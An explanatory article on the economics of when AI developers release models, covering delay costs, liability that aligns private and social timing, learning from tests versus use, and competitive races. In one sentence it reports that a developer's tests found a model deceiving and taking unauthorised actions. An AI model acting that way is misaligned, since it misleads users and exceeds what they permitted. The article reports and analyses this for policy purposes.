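# Incentives that bring AI developers' release dates closer to the socially best date

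## What a release date decides and who pays for delay

A company that has trained a large AI model must choose when to release it. Economists treat this choice as a problem of timing under risk. Releasing the model earlier brings its benefits to the company and its users sooner, but leaves less time to find faults and build protections. Because the company bears only some of the consequences, the date that suits it best can differ from what economists call the socially optimal release time, the date that would be best for everyone, including the company. Governments and private funders could narrow that difference with taxes, liability rules, testing mandates, caps on growth, payments or binding promises. Research on how well these would work is young and mostly theoretical, and several of the main results come from working papers that have not yet been peer reviewed.

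### Training, internal use and release

Training, internal use and release have separate dates. Training ends when the developer stops adjusting the model. Internal use begins when the developer's staff start using it, for instance to write code or run experiments. Release comes when users outside the developer get access, in full or in stages. The gaps can be long. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Its author, miclchen, compiled it from public records with the help of an AI model and then spot-checked it.

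Some models never reach release. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had trained and tested in-house. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, the company will keep the base model and train it further for later versions, so it is hard to say even when training ended. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI gave no new release date. A developer might also hold a model back for its own advantage. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that a company whose model speeds up research has every reason to keep that model to itself.

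A developer can sometimes reverse a release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later the US government ordered it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by switching off Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, for all customers. Fable 5 came back on July 1, after nineteen days offline (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic could switch the models off because customers reach them through its service. A developer can't do this with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anybody may download.

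### What the developer loses by waiting

The cost of delay is what a developer loses for each week it holds back a model it could release. Lost revenue is the most visible part. The policy writer Dean W. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers recoup a significant share of training costs in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. He says every week of delay is "eating into the narrow window" for doing so. Ball was arguing against government limits on access, but his point about lost revenue is plausible whatever one thinks of those limits.

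The amount of money at stake per week is much harder to estimate. In August 2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) put Anthropic's revenue at a rate of more than $65 billion a year, or roughly $1.25 billion a week. Delaying one model by a week loses less than that, because customers keep paying for the older models and some of those who wanted the new one buy it a week later. The loss is the revenue the new model would have added that week, minus whatever the developer recovers afterwards.

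A delay can cost a developer a lot or almost nothing, depending on what its competitors do. Suppose a new model would bring in 10 a week in extra revenue for seven weeks, until a rival releases a better one. If the rival's date is fixed, a week's delay cuts the extra revenue from 70 to 60. If the rival's launch also slips by a week, perhaps because the same rule binds both companies, the seven weeks start later and the developer loses little more than a week's interest on the money.

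The withdrawal of Fable 5 offers a rough check on these figures. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) found that the withdrawal "barely moved" its central forecast for Anthropic, a stock-market listing around late 2026 at a value near $1.1 trillion. The withdrawal raised the odds of bad outcomes, but most of that increase reversed once the government lifted the order. This is one forecaster's judgement about a company whose other models stayed on sale throughout, so it is weak evidence about a small developer with a single product.

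A developer that delays a release may also lose its lead, and with it customers who do not come back. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 tests into an index of language-model capability. GPT-4 held first place on the index for 352 days after its release. From February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook it, to June 2026, 17 models took first place in turn. Their median stay was about seven weeks, and the longest, by OpenAI's o1, was 98 days. If a rival's release date were fixed, four extra weeks of testing would use up more than half of a typical stay at the top.

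These figures measure something narrower than commercial advantage, though. Epoch AI counts any rise in the index as a change of leader, even when the difference lies within the margin of error. Claude Fable 5 missed first place in June 2026 with a score of 161.00 against 161.29 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, although the uncertainty range of each score spans more than ten points. A new leader may also come from the same company, as when OpenAI's o1-mini lost first place to OpenAI's o1 after 96 days. The figures also cover only the time between releases, so they don't show how long any of these models had been finished before its release.

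Epoch AI also calculates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, which helps to bound the value of a lead. Cloutier and colleagues judge that recent open models can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. A developer that waits four months may therefore find that a rough substitute for its model is already free to download, though index scores are a poor guide to whether businesses switch.

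*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper on the timing of AI deployment, lists several reasons why an early release might bring a lasting advantage. Prompts and corrections from users help the developer improve the model, and a better model attracts more users. Customers who have set up an AI agent around their own habits find it hard to switch. Another reason is that a laboratory with better models makes faster progress on the next generation, but this benefit comes from internal use, so a developer that delays release can keep it. The advantage from user data is also in some doubt. The paper cites work by Hagiu and Wright suggesting that the effect weakens where rivals can get similar data or where a model soon stops learning much from more of it.

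The last item on the list, idle staff and computing power, is probably the easiest to overstate. Salaries and data-centre bills continue during a delay, but engineers can turn to safeguards or the next model, and chips set aside for serving the new model can train another or run the old ones. In mid-2026 Anthropic was short of capacity. Willison (2026) recounts that it had planned to take Fable 5 out of its subscriptions for that reason, until competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the plan untenable. When capacity is short, a delay frees computing power for other uses. But Ball points out that investors are building data centres on the assumption of a worldwide market, and restricting a model to a hundred companies for a long time would leave much of that capacity unused.

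### What waiting buys, and what it costs everyone else

Some of the benefit of delay comes from finding faults. OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra found higher rates of deception than in earlier versions and a tendency to take actions the user had not authorised, according to Asianet Newsable. Outside testers add a check that the company does not run itself, but they often get little time. METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do unaided, got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its August 2025 release and worked on it for three weeks. The UK government's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Apollo Research, another evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of that model because the experiments it needed would have taken too long. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business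 days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, according to miclchen. These are only the cases with published durations, and testers may not have worked throughout their access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) attributes the short windows to companies granting access voluntarily, which leaves evaluators dependent on their goodwill.

Delay also gives the developer time to build safeguards. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic and outside groups spent thousands of hours trying to break its protections against misuse. Anthropic says the government still came to believe that somebody had found a way around them. Anthropic used the suspension to build a new classifier, a program that screens for dangerous uses. According to FutureSearch, the model returned with that classifier in place the day after the order ended.

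Finally, other people can use the time to prepare. Anthropic let selected partners use its Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair software flaws before it opened the model to the public. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than three and a half times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. The timing suggests that AI found many of them, but other companies' models were improving in the same months, so Mythos may not explain the whole increase. A disclosed flaw can also still do harm until users install the repair.

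But users and the wider public lose when a release is delayed. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a large gap between internal and public models makes it harder for society to follow what AI can do, concentrates power in a few companies, and postpones useful applications, including safety research. Attempts to estimate such losses in money are crude. Traders Union's *Garry Tan* relays an estimate by Tan, who heads the start-up investor Y Combinator, that the Fable 5 ban cost software developers $12 million an hour. He multiplied 5 million developers by $90 an hour, by the 17.8% of work that Fable had been doing, and by a 15% gain in productivity. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that all 5 million are working in the same hour and that nobody recovers any of the gain by switching to another model.

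Some harm occurs before a system is released. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a theoretical model of when to release open-weight systems, subtracts both that harm and a yearly cost of delay multiplied by the length of the delay, τ. It discounts the benefits and later harms for the time that has passed. A regulator should therefore credit a delay only with the harm it prevents or postpones, since harm from other sources continues during the delay.

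### Why the developer does not wait

Suppose that waiting another week would cost a developer 40 and benefit other people by 100, after subtracting what they lose by not having the model. Waiting would be better overall by 60, but the developer considers only its own loss of 40, so it releases the model.

The 100 is an externality, a benefit or harm that falls on people other than the one who decides. For example, when attackers take over an AI agent that has access to many systems, the damage can spread to a firm's customers, its partners and critical infrastructure. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) shows in a formal model that a firm that does not pay for this outside damage may deploy more AI than is socially best, even when fear of its own losses already makes it cautious. Users also often gain more from a model than they pay for it, and a developer that ignores this gain may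 release too late. Whether it releases too early or too late depends on whether the ignored harm or the ignored benefit is larger.

Now suppose that a second developer would lose 130 by waiting a week, with the same 100 of harm at stake. This developer should release now, because waiting would leave society worse off by 30. But nobody outside the two companies knows which would lose 40 and which would lose 130. Each loss is private information, something the developer knows or believes that a regulator cannot observe. If the regulator asks developers about their losses and exempts any that report a high one, both will report a high one.

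Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead self-interested parties with private information to a chosen outcome. In this example, the regulator can charge 100 to any developer that releases a week early. A developer that would lose 40 by waiting then prefers to wait, while one that would lose 130 pays the charge and releases. The regulator doesn't need to know either developer's cost of waiting, but it does need to know that the harm from early release is 100. If the developer also has the better estimate of that harm, the charge is harder to set, and much of the theory deals with this case.

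### The regulator and the funder

A regulator, a public body with legal power over developers, can see when a model is released and which harms later come to light. It can also act quickly. When the order against Fable 5 arrived, Anthropic had to disable the model at once. But the letter containing the order gave no specific details of the security concern, and acting quickly doesn't guarantee that the regulator has judged the risk well.

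A government knows less about the company itself, because private costs of delay, internal test results and the developer's own beliefs about danger mostly stay inside unless a law or an agreement requires their disclosure. The Fable 5 dispute ended in such an agreement. According to TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back*, the government lifted its order after Anthropic agreed to government evaluation of its models, to share information about safeguards and to report vulnerabilities promptly. Power over release also covers only part of a model's life. Laws differ on whether they apply to a developer's internal use, and a company ordered to delay release may keep using the model itself.

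A funder is anyone willing to pay developers to wait, such as a government, a charitable foundation or a group of firms that expect to suffer from an early release. It cannot force developers to wait. In the example above, an offer of 50 would persuade the developer with a cost of 40 and would still leave other people better off, even if they had to raise the money themselves. The funder can check whether the model is on sale and withhold payment if it is, but it cannot observe whether the developer would have waited anyway. For example, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, so a funder that had offered money for that delay would have paid for something that was going to happen without the payment.

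## How one developer's best date differs from society's

The choice between losing 40 by waiting and sparing other people 100 is simple because both numbers are certain. Before a real release, nobody knows whether the model will do harm, and a major reason to wait is to find out. Choi and colleagues account for this uncertainty in an analysis that begins with a single developer and no rivals. That case shows how far the developer's best date can be from society's even without competition.

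### Two periods and one decision

The developer can release its AI model in the first of two periods, in the second, or never. The model is either safe or unsafe, and λ is the probability, as judged at the start, that it is unsafe. A safe model earns the developer a profit of 1 in each period it is on sale and gives consumers a benefit of C beyond what they pay. An unsafe model causes harm of D, and the developer is liable for L of it. C, D and L are multiples of the profit from one period of safe sales, so a D of 10 means harm ten times as large as that profit.

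If the developer releases in the first period, everyone knows by the end of that period whether the model is safe. Choi and colleagues assume that the developer can then withdraw an unsafe model, so the harm happens only once. If the developer waits, it spends the first period on pre-release testing. The tests never flag a safe model, and they flag an unsafe one with probability β, so a clean result makes it more likely that the model is safe but doesn't prove it. The weight of the second period relative to the first is δ, which can be greater than 1, for instance if the second period represents a longer stretch of sales.

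Releasing at once gives the developer an expected payoff of

(1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL

because a safe model earns profit in both periods and an unsafe one costs L once. Testing first gives it

δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L]

because it earns nothing in the first period, and later pays L only if the model is unsafe and the tests missed it. Subtracting the second payoff from the first leaves (1 − λ) − λ[1 − δ(1 − β)]L. Here 1 − λ is the profit the developer expects to give up by waiting, and the rest is the liability it avoids by testing, which shrinks as the tests miss more. Releasing at once is better for the developer when

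λ < 1 / (1 + [1 − δ(1 − β)]L).

The calculation for society has the same form. Society gains 1 + C from a safe model instead of 1, and it loses D from an unsafe one instead of L, since a liability payment only moves money from the developer to somebody else. Society therefore prefers immediate release when

λ < (1 + C) / ((1 + C) + [1 − δ(1 − β)]D).

Both formulas hold only if the tests are reasonably good, with β above δ/(1 + δ). If the two periods count equally, the tests must catch more than half of unsafe models. With weaker tests, waiting a period is never worthwhile, so the only choice is between releasing at once and not releasing at all. Above a certain level of risk, release is not worthwhile even after a clean test. That level is 1/(1 + (1 − β)L) for the developer and (1 + C)/((1 + C) + (1 − β)D) for society.

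### A worked example

Suppose consumers gain as much from a safe model as the developer does (C = 1), an unsafe model does harm of 10, and the developer bears only 1 of it. The periods count equally (δ = 1), and the tests catch 80% of unsafe models (β = 0.8). The expression in square brackets is then 0.8. The developer's threshold is 1/1.8, or about 0.56, and society's is 2/10, or 0.20. When the risk is between 0.20 and 0.56, the developer releases at once, although society would be better off if the developer tested first.

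At a risk of 0.3, for example, the developer expects a payoff of 1.1 from immediate release and 0.64 from testing first, so it releases immediately. Society's expected payoff, which includes the developer's, is −0.2 from immediate release and 0.8 from testing first. Compared with testing first, immediate release gains the developer 0.46 but loses society 1.0.

The gap is worst when the risk is between 0.50 and 0.56. In that range, the developer would release the model immediately, but society would not want it released even after a clean test, because the test misses 20% of unsafe models and those would do too much damage.

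### The liability that closes the gap

The two thresholds are equal when L = D/(1 + C), which in the example is 10/2 = 5. The developer receives half of the benefit of a safe model, and with a liability of 5 it also pays half of the harm of an unsafe one. All its payoffs are then half of society's, so the same choice is best for both. At a risk of 0.3, the developer now expects −0.1 from immediate release and 0.4 from testing first, so it tests first.

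Making the developer pay for all the harm makes it too cautious. With L = 10, the developer releases at once only if the risk is below 0.11. At a risk of 0.15, it tests first because it expects 0.55 that way and only 0.2 from immediate release. Society then gains 1.4, which is 0.5 less than the 1.9 it would have gained from immediate release. Full liability would also lead the developer to abandon some models that society would want released after a clean test.

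| Who decides | Releases at once if the risk is below | Never releases if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| Society | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Developer, L = 1 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Developer, L = 5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Developer, L = 10 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

Between the two figures in each row, the best course is to test first and release if the result is clean.

Full liability is too much here only because the developer doesn't receive the full benefit. If C were 0, the developer should be liable for all of D. In Choi and colleagues' terms, the general rule is that the ratio of the harm the developer escapes paying for to the harm it pays for should equal the ratio of consumers' benefit to its profit.

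A regulator who uses this rule doesn't need to know λ, β or δ, because the developer takes them into account, but the rule depends on the developer judging the risk well. With a liability of 5, a developer that puts the risk at 0.1 will release at once even if the true risk is 0.3, because liability doesn't change its estimate. The rule also assumes that the developer can pay L. When there are two developers, the rule aligns their joint profit with society's interest, but each may still release early to get ahead of the other.

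### Whether people learn by waiting or from use

β measures how much people can learn without releasing anything, and it has a large effect on the best date. If the tests in the example caught every unsafe model, immediate release would be best for society only at a risk below 0.17. If they caught half or fewer, it would be best at any risk up to 0.29. Two earlier papers give opposite advice about AI largely because they make opposite assumptions about how people learn.

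Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly a whole economy should adopt a new general-purpose technology. This differs from a developer's choice of release date, but nobody can adopt a model before its release. In their analysis, the technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, a disaster that would come at a random time. Each year without a disaster therefore makes people a little more confident that none will come. If one does, some sectors can't return to the old technology.

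A sector that adopts early gets extra output now but risks being stuck with a harmful technology later. It should adopt once the extra output exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance of a disaster at that moment times the chance of being stuck times the value that would then be lost. Sectors where the potential damage is small should adopt first. Under weak conditions, adoption should begin slowly and speed up only after people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

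Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a numerical example. They set the chance of disaster at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for less severe misuse. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The damage is between one and five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years. Learning is slow under these assumptions. By the paper's formula, 20 years without a disaster reduce the estimated chance of one only from 20% to about 8%.

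If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take even longer, almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because the damage grows along with the technology's capabilities, and because more of the benefit moves into the distant future, so a short delay now matters less. This holds only when the damage is larger than what the technology produces. In sectors where the damage is smaller, adoption should still be gradual, but faster growth is a reason to speed it up.

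In this analysis, the externality leads unregulated firms to adopt too early, and possibly in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A single tax on use would delay every firm without changing the order. Barring the most dangerous sectors from adopting until a set date could change the order, and Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some rule of this kind is better than no regulation.

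These results depend on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that people learn about harms at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. They assume this for simplicity and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning", but in his main case people learn only from use. The more widely they adopt AI in the first of two periods, the more likely they are to see any harm before the second.

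Learning from use can make it worthwhile to adopt AI despite a higher chance of harm. Suppose there are two periods that count equally, and using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 per period but does damage of 4 per period if it turns out to be harmful. With a 30% chance of harm, one period of use loses 0.2 on average, but it also reveals whether AI is harmful. There is a 70% chance that it isn't, and people then gain 1 in the second period, so the expected total is a gain of 0.5. Adopting AI everywhere immediately is worthwhile up to a 40% chance of harm, compared with 25% if there were nothing to learn.

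That assumes people can stop using AI when they discover the harm. If they can't, Gans finds reasons to take a middle course. In the same example, with a 20% chance of harm, people who could learn nothing would adopt AI everywhere, and the prospect of learning makes it better to start with about two-thirds of uses. With a 28% chance, they would otherwise have adopted nothing, and it becomes worthwhile to start with about 43%. The January 2024 manuscript prints some of its formulas with slips in the algebra, so these figures follow the payoffs it sets out. The journal *Economic Policy* published Gans's paper in 2025. Gans compares adoption in the first period with what it would be if nobody could learn anything:

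| How people learn | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower if they would otherwise have adopted AI; faster if they would have held back, unless the risk is too high |
| In the lab | No change | Slower if they would otherwise have adopted AI; no change if they would have held back |

The right assumption probably differs from one harm to another. Gans argues that lab learning works when a product behaves much the same in the laboratory as outside, which is why authorities screen drugs and building materials in advance. It works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. Chatbots might discourage students by making assessment harder, yet give them new ways to learn over the longer term, and testing the model itself would not show which effect is larger. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*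 adds misinformation and the replacement of workers to the harms that are hard to assess before real use. In-house tests were enough, however, for OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

The case for learning from use also depends on the size of the harm. Gans says he is mainly concerned with harms that have precedents, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cybersecurity threats. If the damage in the example above were 100 instead of 4, learning from use would justify full adoption only when the risk was below about 2%. Harm may also take years to appear, in which case a period of use would reveal less than either Gans or Choi and colleagues assume.

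A small trial is a step between laboratory tests and full use. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a theoretical paper on when businesses should adopt AI, finds that a pilot is better than deploying immediately or waiting passively if it costs little and the firm learns enough from it. The firm has more reason to deploy now if it learns mostly by running the system in production, and more reason to go in stages if it can learn what it needs from pilots. The paper covers the firm's own gains but not harm to others, but what can be learned from a small trial also matters for a release. A trial with a few hundred users may reveal that a model gives dangerous instructions, though it won't reveal what happens to schools when every pupil has the model.

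The timing of a pause can matter too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares early and later pauses of equal length for safety research. Pausing later might make the research more productive because stronger models would be available, but the earlier stages of development would go ahead with less protection. The paper finds that a later pause is better only if stronger models do make research more productive and knowledge gained early would have faded. In its main scenario neither is true, and the early pause is best.

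### Whether a release can be undone

Choi and colleagues note that learning a model is unsafe is worth nothing if the developer can't withdraw it. In the example, the harm would then occur in both periods, and the threshold for immediate release would fall from 0.20 to 0.10 for society and from 0.56 to 0.36 for the developer. Both would become more cautious, but the developer's threshold would still be more than three times society's.

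Because nobody can recall downloaded weights, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* adds a one-time loss to open-weight releases. For hosted models, the paper sets this loss at zero in its baseline and then varies it, because they can also cause lasting losses, for instance if somebody breaks into the provider. So, other things equal, the best date for a model may be later if the developer plans to publish its weights.

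Reversing a release takes more than switching the model off. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning. Gans points out that users also need something to switch to. If all the leading models use a similar design and that design turns out to be the problem, withdrawing one of them doesn't help much, so he favours public funding for designs that the market neglects.

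Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, applies similar reasoning to companies' own behaviour, treating a release as an option that a company can use now or keep for later. He argues that this explains why AI companies go quiet for long periods, then publish a burst of reversible patches, and only rarely make a big change that is hard to reverse. He proposes looking for this pattern in companies' release notes and evaluation reports. If he is right, companies already take some account of reversibility, but they weigh the risk to themselves rather than to society.

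### What the public loses while it waits

The example assumes that consumers' benefit equals the developer's profit, but the real benefit may be much higher. In the working paper *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked representative samples of American adults how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the average answer was $124.50. With 115 million adult users, that comes to $172 billion a year, or about $3.3 billion a week. The median answer was only $11.40, so a minority of users who value chatbots very highly account for most of the total.

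Collis estimates that Americans gained $97 billion from generative AI in 2024, while companies took in about $7 billion from it in the United States, so about 93% of the gains went to consumers. If C were 14 times the developer's gain, the worked example would reach the opposite conclusion. Immediate release would be best for society up to a risk of 0.65, but the developer's threshold would stay at 0.56, making it too cautious. The liability that aligns the two would fall from 5 to about 0.67, which is less than the developer already pays.

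However, 14 may be the wrong ratio. Using profit instead of revenue would make it higher, because profit is smaller. But the survey measures the value of having chatbots at all, and when a release is delayed, users lose only the difference between the new model and the ones they already have. Counting only that difference would make the ratio much lower. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, the value that individual users put on these tools fell slightly between March and July 2026, although Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. A survey of this kind probably can't detect what a single new model adds. It also leaves out what businesses gain and any harm to people other than the users.

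The case for speed looks stronger still if advanced AI could cure diseases or slow ageing. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". Counting only the interests of people alive now, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many of the settings he tries, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

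Bostrom's result depends heavily on whose interests count. In his own post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says the paper leaves out important factors, including an impersonal view concerned with minimising existential risk. Under such a view, the loss from extinction would also include everyone who might have lived later, so D would be vastly larger. Haggstrom is much more critical in *full speed ahead*, where he rejects the argument and calls AI accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, so Bostrom's argument counts his interests, but he believes the race towards superintelligence reduces his chances of living to 65.

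### The quantities nobody can yet measure

Published estimates of λ are mostly opinions about advanced AI in general. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20% in 2023, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperforms humans on all tasks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses 15% for catastrophe in its own calculations and reports that median forecasts of extinction are often about 5%.

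At the low end, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that scholars should assign a low probability to such a catastrophe in the near term until there is concrete evidence of the required capabilities and failures. Its data stop in 2025, and it allows that progress might accelerate later. None of these figures is the probability that a particular model released on a particular day is unsafe. But if someone used them that way in the worked example, where society's threshold is 0.20, some would support immediate release and others testing.

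Uncertainty about D matters even more. If the harm were 1,000 times the developer's profit instead of 10 times, society's threshold would fall from 20% to about 0.25%, so people who agree on the risk could still disagree completely about the date. A regulator needs to know D, but not λ, to set the aligning liability. Acemoglu and Lensman say there is a "huge amount of uncertainty" about the values in their analysis. They also assume that society doesn't mind risk for its own sake, and cite work by Charles Jones showing that the answer changes a great deal if it does.

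Even β may be hard for developers to measure, although they run the tests. They would need a collection of models known to be unsafe and a record of which ones the tests caught. They could plant faults in a model and count how many the testers find, but the resulting share would apply only to the kinds of fault somebody had thought to plant. The faults that matter most for the release date may be ones nobody has thought of.

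## How competition changes the release date

The right liability can make a single developer's best choice match society's, but a rival changes the developer's incentives. It has a reason to hurry, because releasing first may let it keep customers it would otherwise have to share, and a reason to wait, because releasing second lets it see what happens to the other model. Choi and colleagues study both motives by adding a second developer to their two-period analysis. Qi's *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026), an unrefereed draft marked "preliminary and incomplete", lets two developers choose any release date.

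### Two developers with perfect tests

In Choi and colleagues' version, each developer can release in the first period, or test its model and release in the second. A developer that has the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe model and pays L if the model is unsafe, as before. If both models are on sale, each developer gets half the profit or bears half the liability. But if one released first and its model proved safe, it keeps a share k of the market when the other releases. This share is more than a half and measures the first-mover advantage.

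The two models' risks may also be related, because developers build their models in similar ways and may make the same mistakes. The correlation ρ is 0 if the risks are independent, and 1 if the models are always both safe or both unsafe.

In the simplest case, tests catch every unsafe model. A developer then learns nothing from an early release that it couldn't learn by testing, so the only reason to release early is to get ahead of the rival, which economists call preemption. Suppose the risk λ is 0.55, the loss L is 1 and the two periods count equally (δ = 1). In the first period, a developer that releases early has a 45% chance of earning 1 and a 55% chance of losing 1, so it expects to lose 0.10. A developer without a rival would test first.

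The gain from going first is

Ep = δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(k − 1/2)

where (1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ) is the chance that both models are safe and k − 1/2 is the extra market share. The extra share is worth something only if both models are safe, since otherwise at most one of them is on sale in the second period. With ρ at 0.8, the chance that both are safe is 0.40.

A developer that releases early alone bears the whole expected loss of 0.10. If its rival releases early too, they split the market and the developer bears only 0.05. It will therefore release early whatever its rival does if Ep is above 0.10, and wait whatever its rival does if Ep is below 0.05. Between those values, it does best by matching its rival. The table gives each developer's expected payoff for three values of k.

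| Leader's later share (k) | Gain from going first (Ep) | Both wait | Release early alone | Wait while the rival releases | Both release early | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.20 | Both release early |
| 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 | Either both release early or both wait |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 | Both wait |

At k = 0.9 the developers end up in a race to the bottom, in which each earns 0.20. If both had waited, each would have earned 0.25. At k = 0.7 neither developer wants to release first, but each would release if it expected the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. A rumour that a rival is about to release could start it.

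The developers lose only 0.05 each in such a race, but society can lose far more. With the values from the earlier example, where consumers gain as much as the developer and an unsafe model does harm of 10, society's expected gain is 1.0 if both developers wait, and its expected loss is 3.6 if both release early.

The main cause of that loss is the harm that a developer doesn't pay for, not competition. With perfect tests, society would want a developer to test first whenever the risk is above 0.17. A lone developer with a liability of 1 releases at once at any risk up to 0.50. Two rivals with k at 0.9 both release at once up to about 0.58, and might do so up to 0.63. Most of the gap between 0.17 and 0.58 therefore exists even without a second developer.

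Raising the liability to 5, the level that aligns a lone developer with society here, lowers the lone developer's limit to 0.17. The two rivals still both release immediately up to a risk of about 0.22, and might do so up to 0.26. Competition therefore still leaves a gap at this level of liability, though a narrow one in this example.

Similar models make the race more likely. If the two risks were unrelated, the gain from going first at k = 0.9 would fall from 0.16 to 0.08, and both developers might wait. Choi and colleagues therefore want governments to encourage more varied designs, for instance by giving academic researchers computing power and data. They also favour public support for open-weight models, which would reduce the leader's advantage by giving customers an alternative. They concede that governments may have few tools for changing either the leader's advantage or the similarity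 between models.

Qi is less sure that open-weight models help, finding that they could raise or lower welfare overall. A developer that trails its rival, such as Meta with Llama in Qi's example, may give its model away because it has little to lose in sales and earns its money elsewhere. A leader that expects this has a reason to release sooner and sell what it can before the free model arrives.

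### Waiting for a rival to go first

Real tests miss some faults, so a release reveals more than a test does. If two models are alike, a developer can learn whether its own is safe by letting its rival release first.

Suppose the models are either both safe or both unsafe, the risk is 0.6, tests catch 75% of unsafe models, and k is 0.6. L and δ are still 1. If both developers wait, each tests its model, releases it after a clean result, and expects to earn 0.07. If one goes first, it expects to earn 0.04, while the other expects 0.16 because it enters the market only after the first model has proved safe. If both release at once, each expects 0.10.

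Each developer does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so both wait and earn 0.07. They would have earned 0.10 by releasing together. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry.

Whether waiting makes society worse off depends on the size of the harm. If an unsafe model did harm of 2, society would expect 0.40 from two immediate releases and 0.28 from two delayed ones, so waiting would leave everybody worse off. If the harm were 10, society would expect to lose 1.8 if both developers waited and 4.4 if both released at once. Choi and colleagues prove more generally that when the harm is large enough and the second period doesn't count for much more than the first, society prefers that nobody release in the first period. So when developers of the most dangerous models wait for each other, they do what society prefers, although that isn't why they wait.

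The result also depends on each developer keeping its test results to itself. If the two pooled their results, and their tests missed faults independently, an unsafe model would get past both tests only one time in 16. Each developer would then expect to earn 0.18 by waiting, more than it would from an immediate release. In practice, two developers using similar tests on similar models would probably miss many of the same faults, so the gain from sharing would be smaller.

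A developer may also wait in the hope that its rival will fail. If the two models' risks are unrelated and the first mover has no advantage, the developer learns nothing useful about its own model from the rival's release. But when the risk is above a half, the rival will probably have to withdraw, leaving the whole market to the developer that waited.

The level of risk largely determines which of the two faults can occur. If L and δ are both 1, and developers wait whenever both waiting and both releasing are possible equilibria, a race to the bottom is possible at risks from 0.50 to 0.64 when k is 0.9, and from 0.50 to 0.55 when k is 0.6. At higher risks, developers may instead wait too long for each other. Once the risk passes about 0.73, no developer releases in the first period, which is the right choice if only the developers' profits count. Within these ranges, both faults tend to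 appear when tests are of middling quality, so modestly better testing doesn't reliably reduce either.

It is hard to tell from outside whether any AI developer has held back a finished model to learn from a rival's, because an unreleased model looks the same to the public whether it is finished or still needs work.

### A race in which any date is possible

Two periods are enough to show the motives but not how far the date might move. In Qi's numerical example, a model's quality after a development time t is 1 − e^(−t), so it rises quickly at first and then more slowly towards a maximum of 1. The model's value to customers equals its quality. A developer discounts future income at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time. The first developer to release gets 70% of the market and the second gets 30%. If they release together, they split it.

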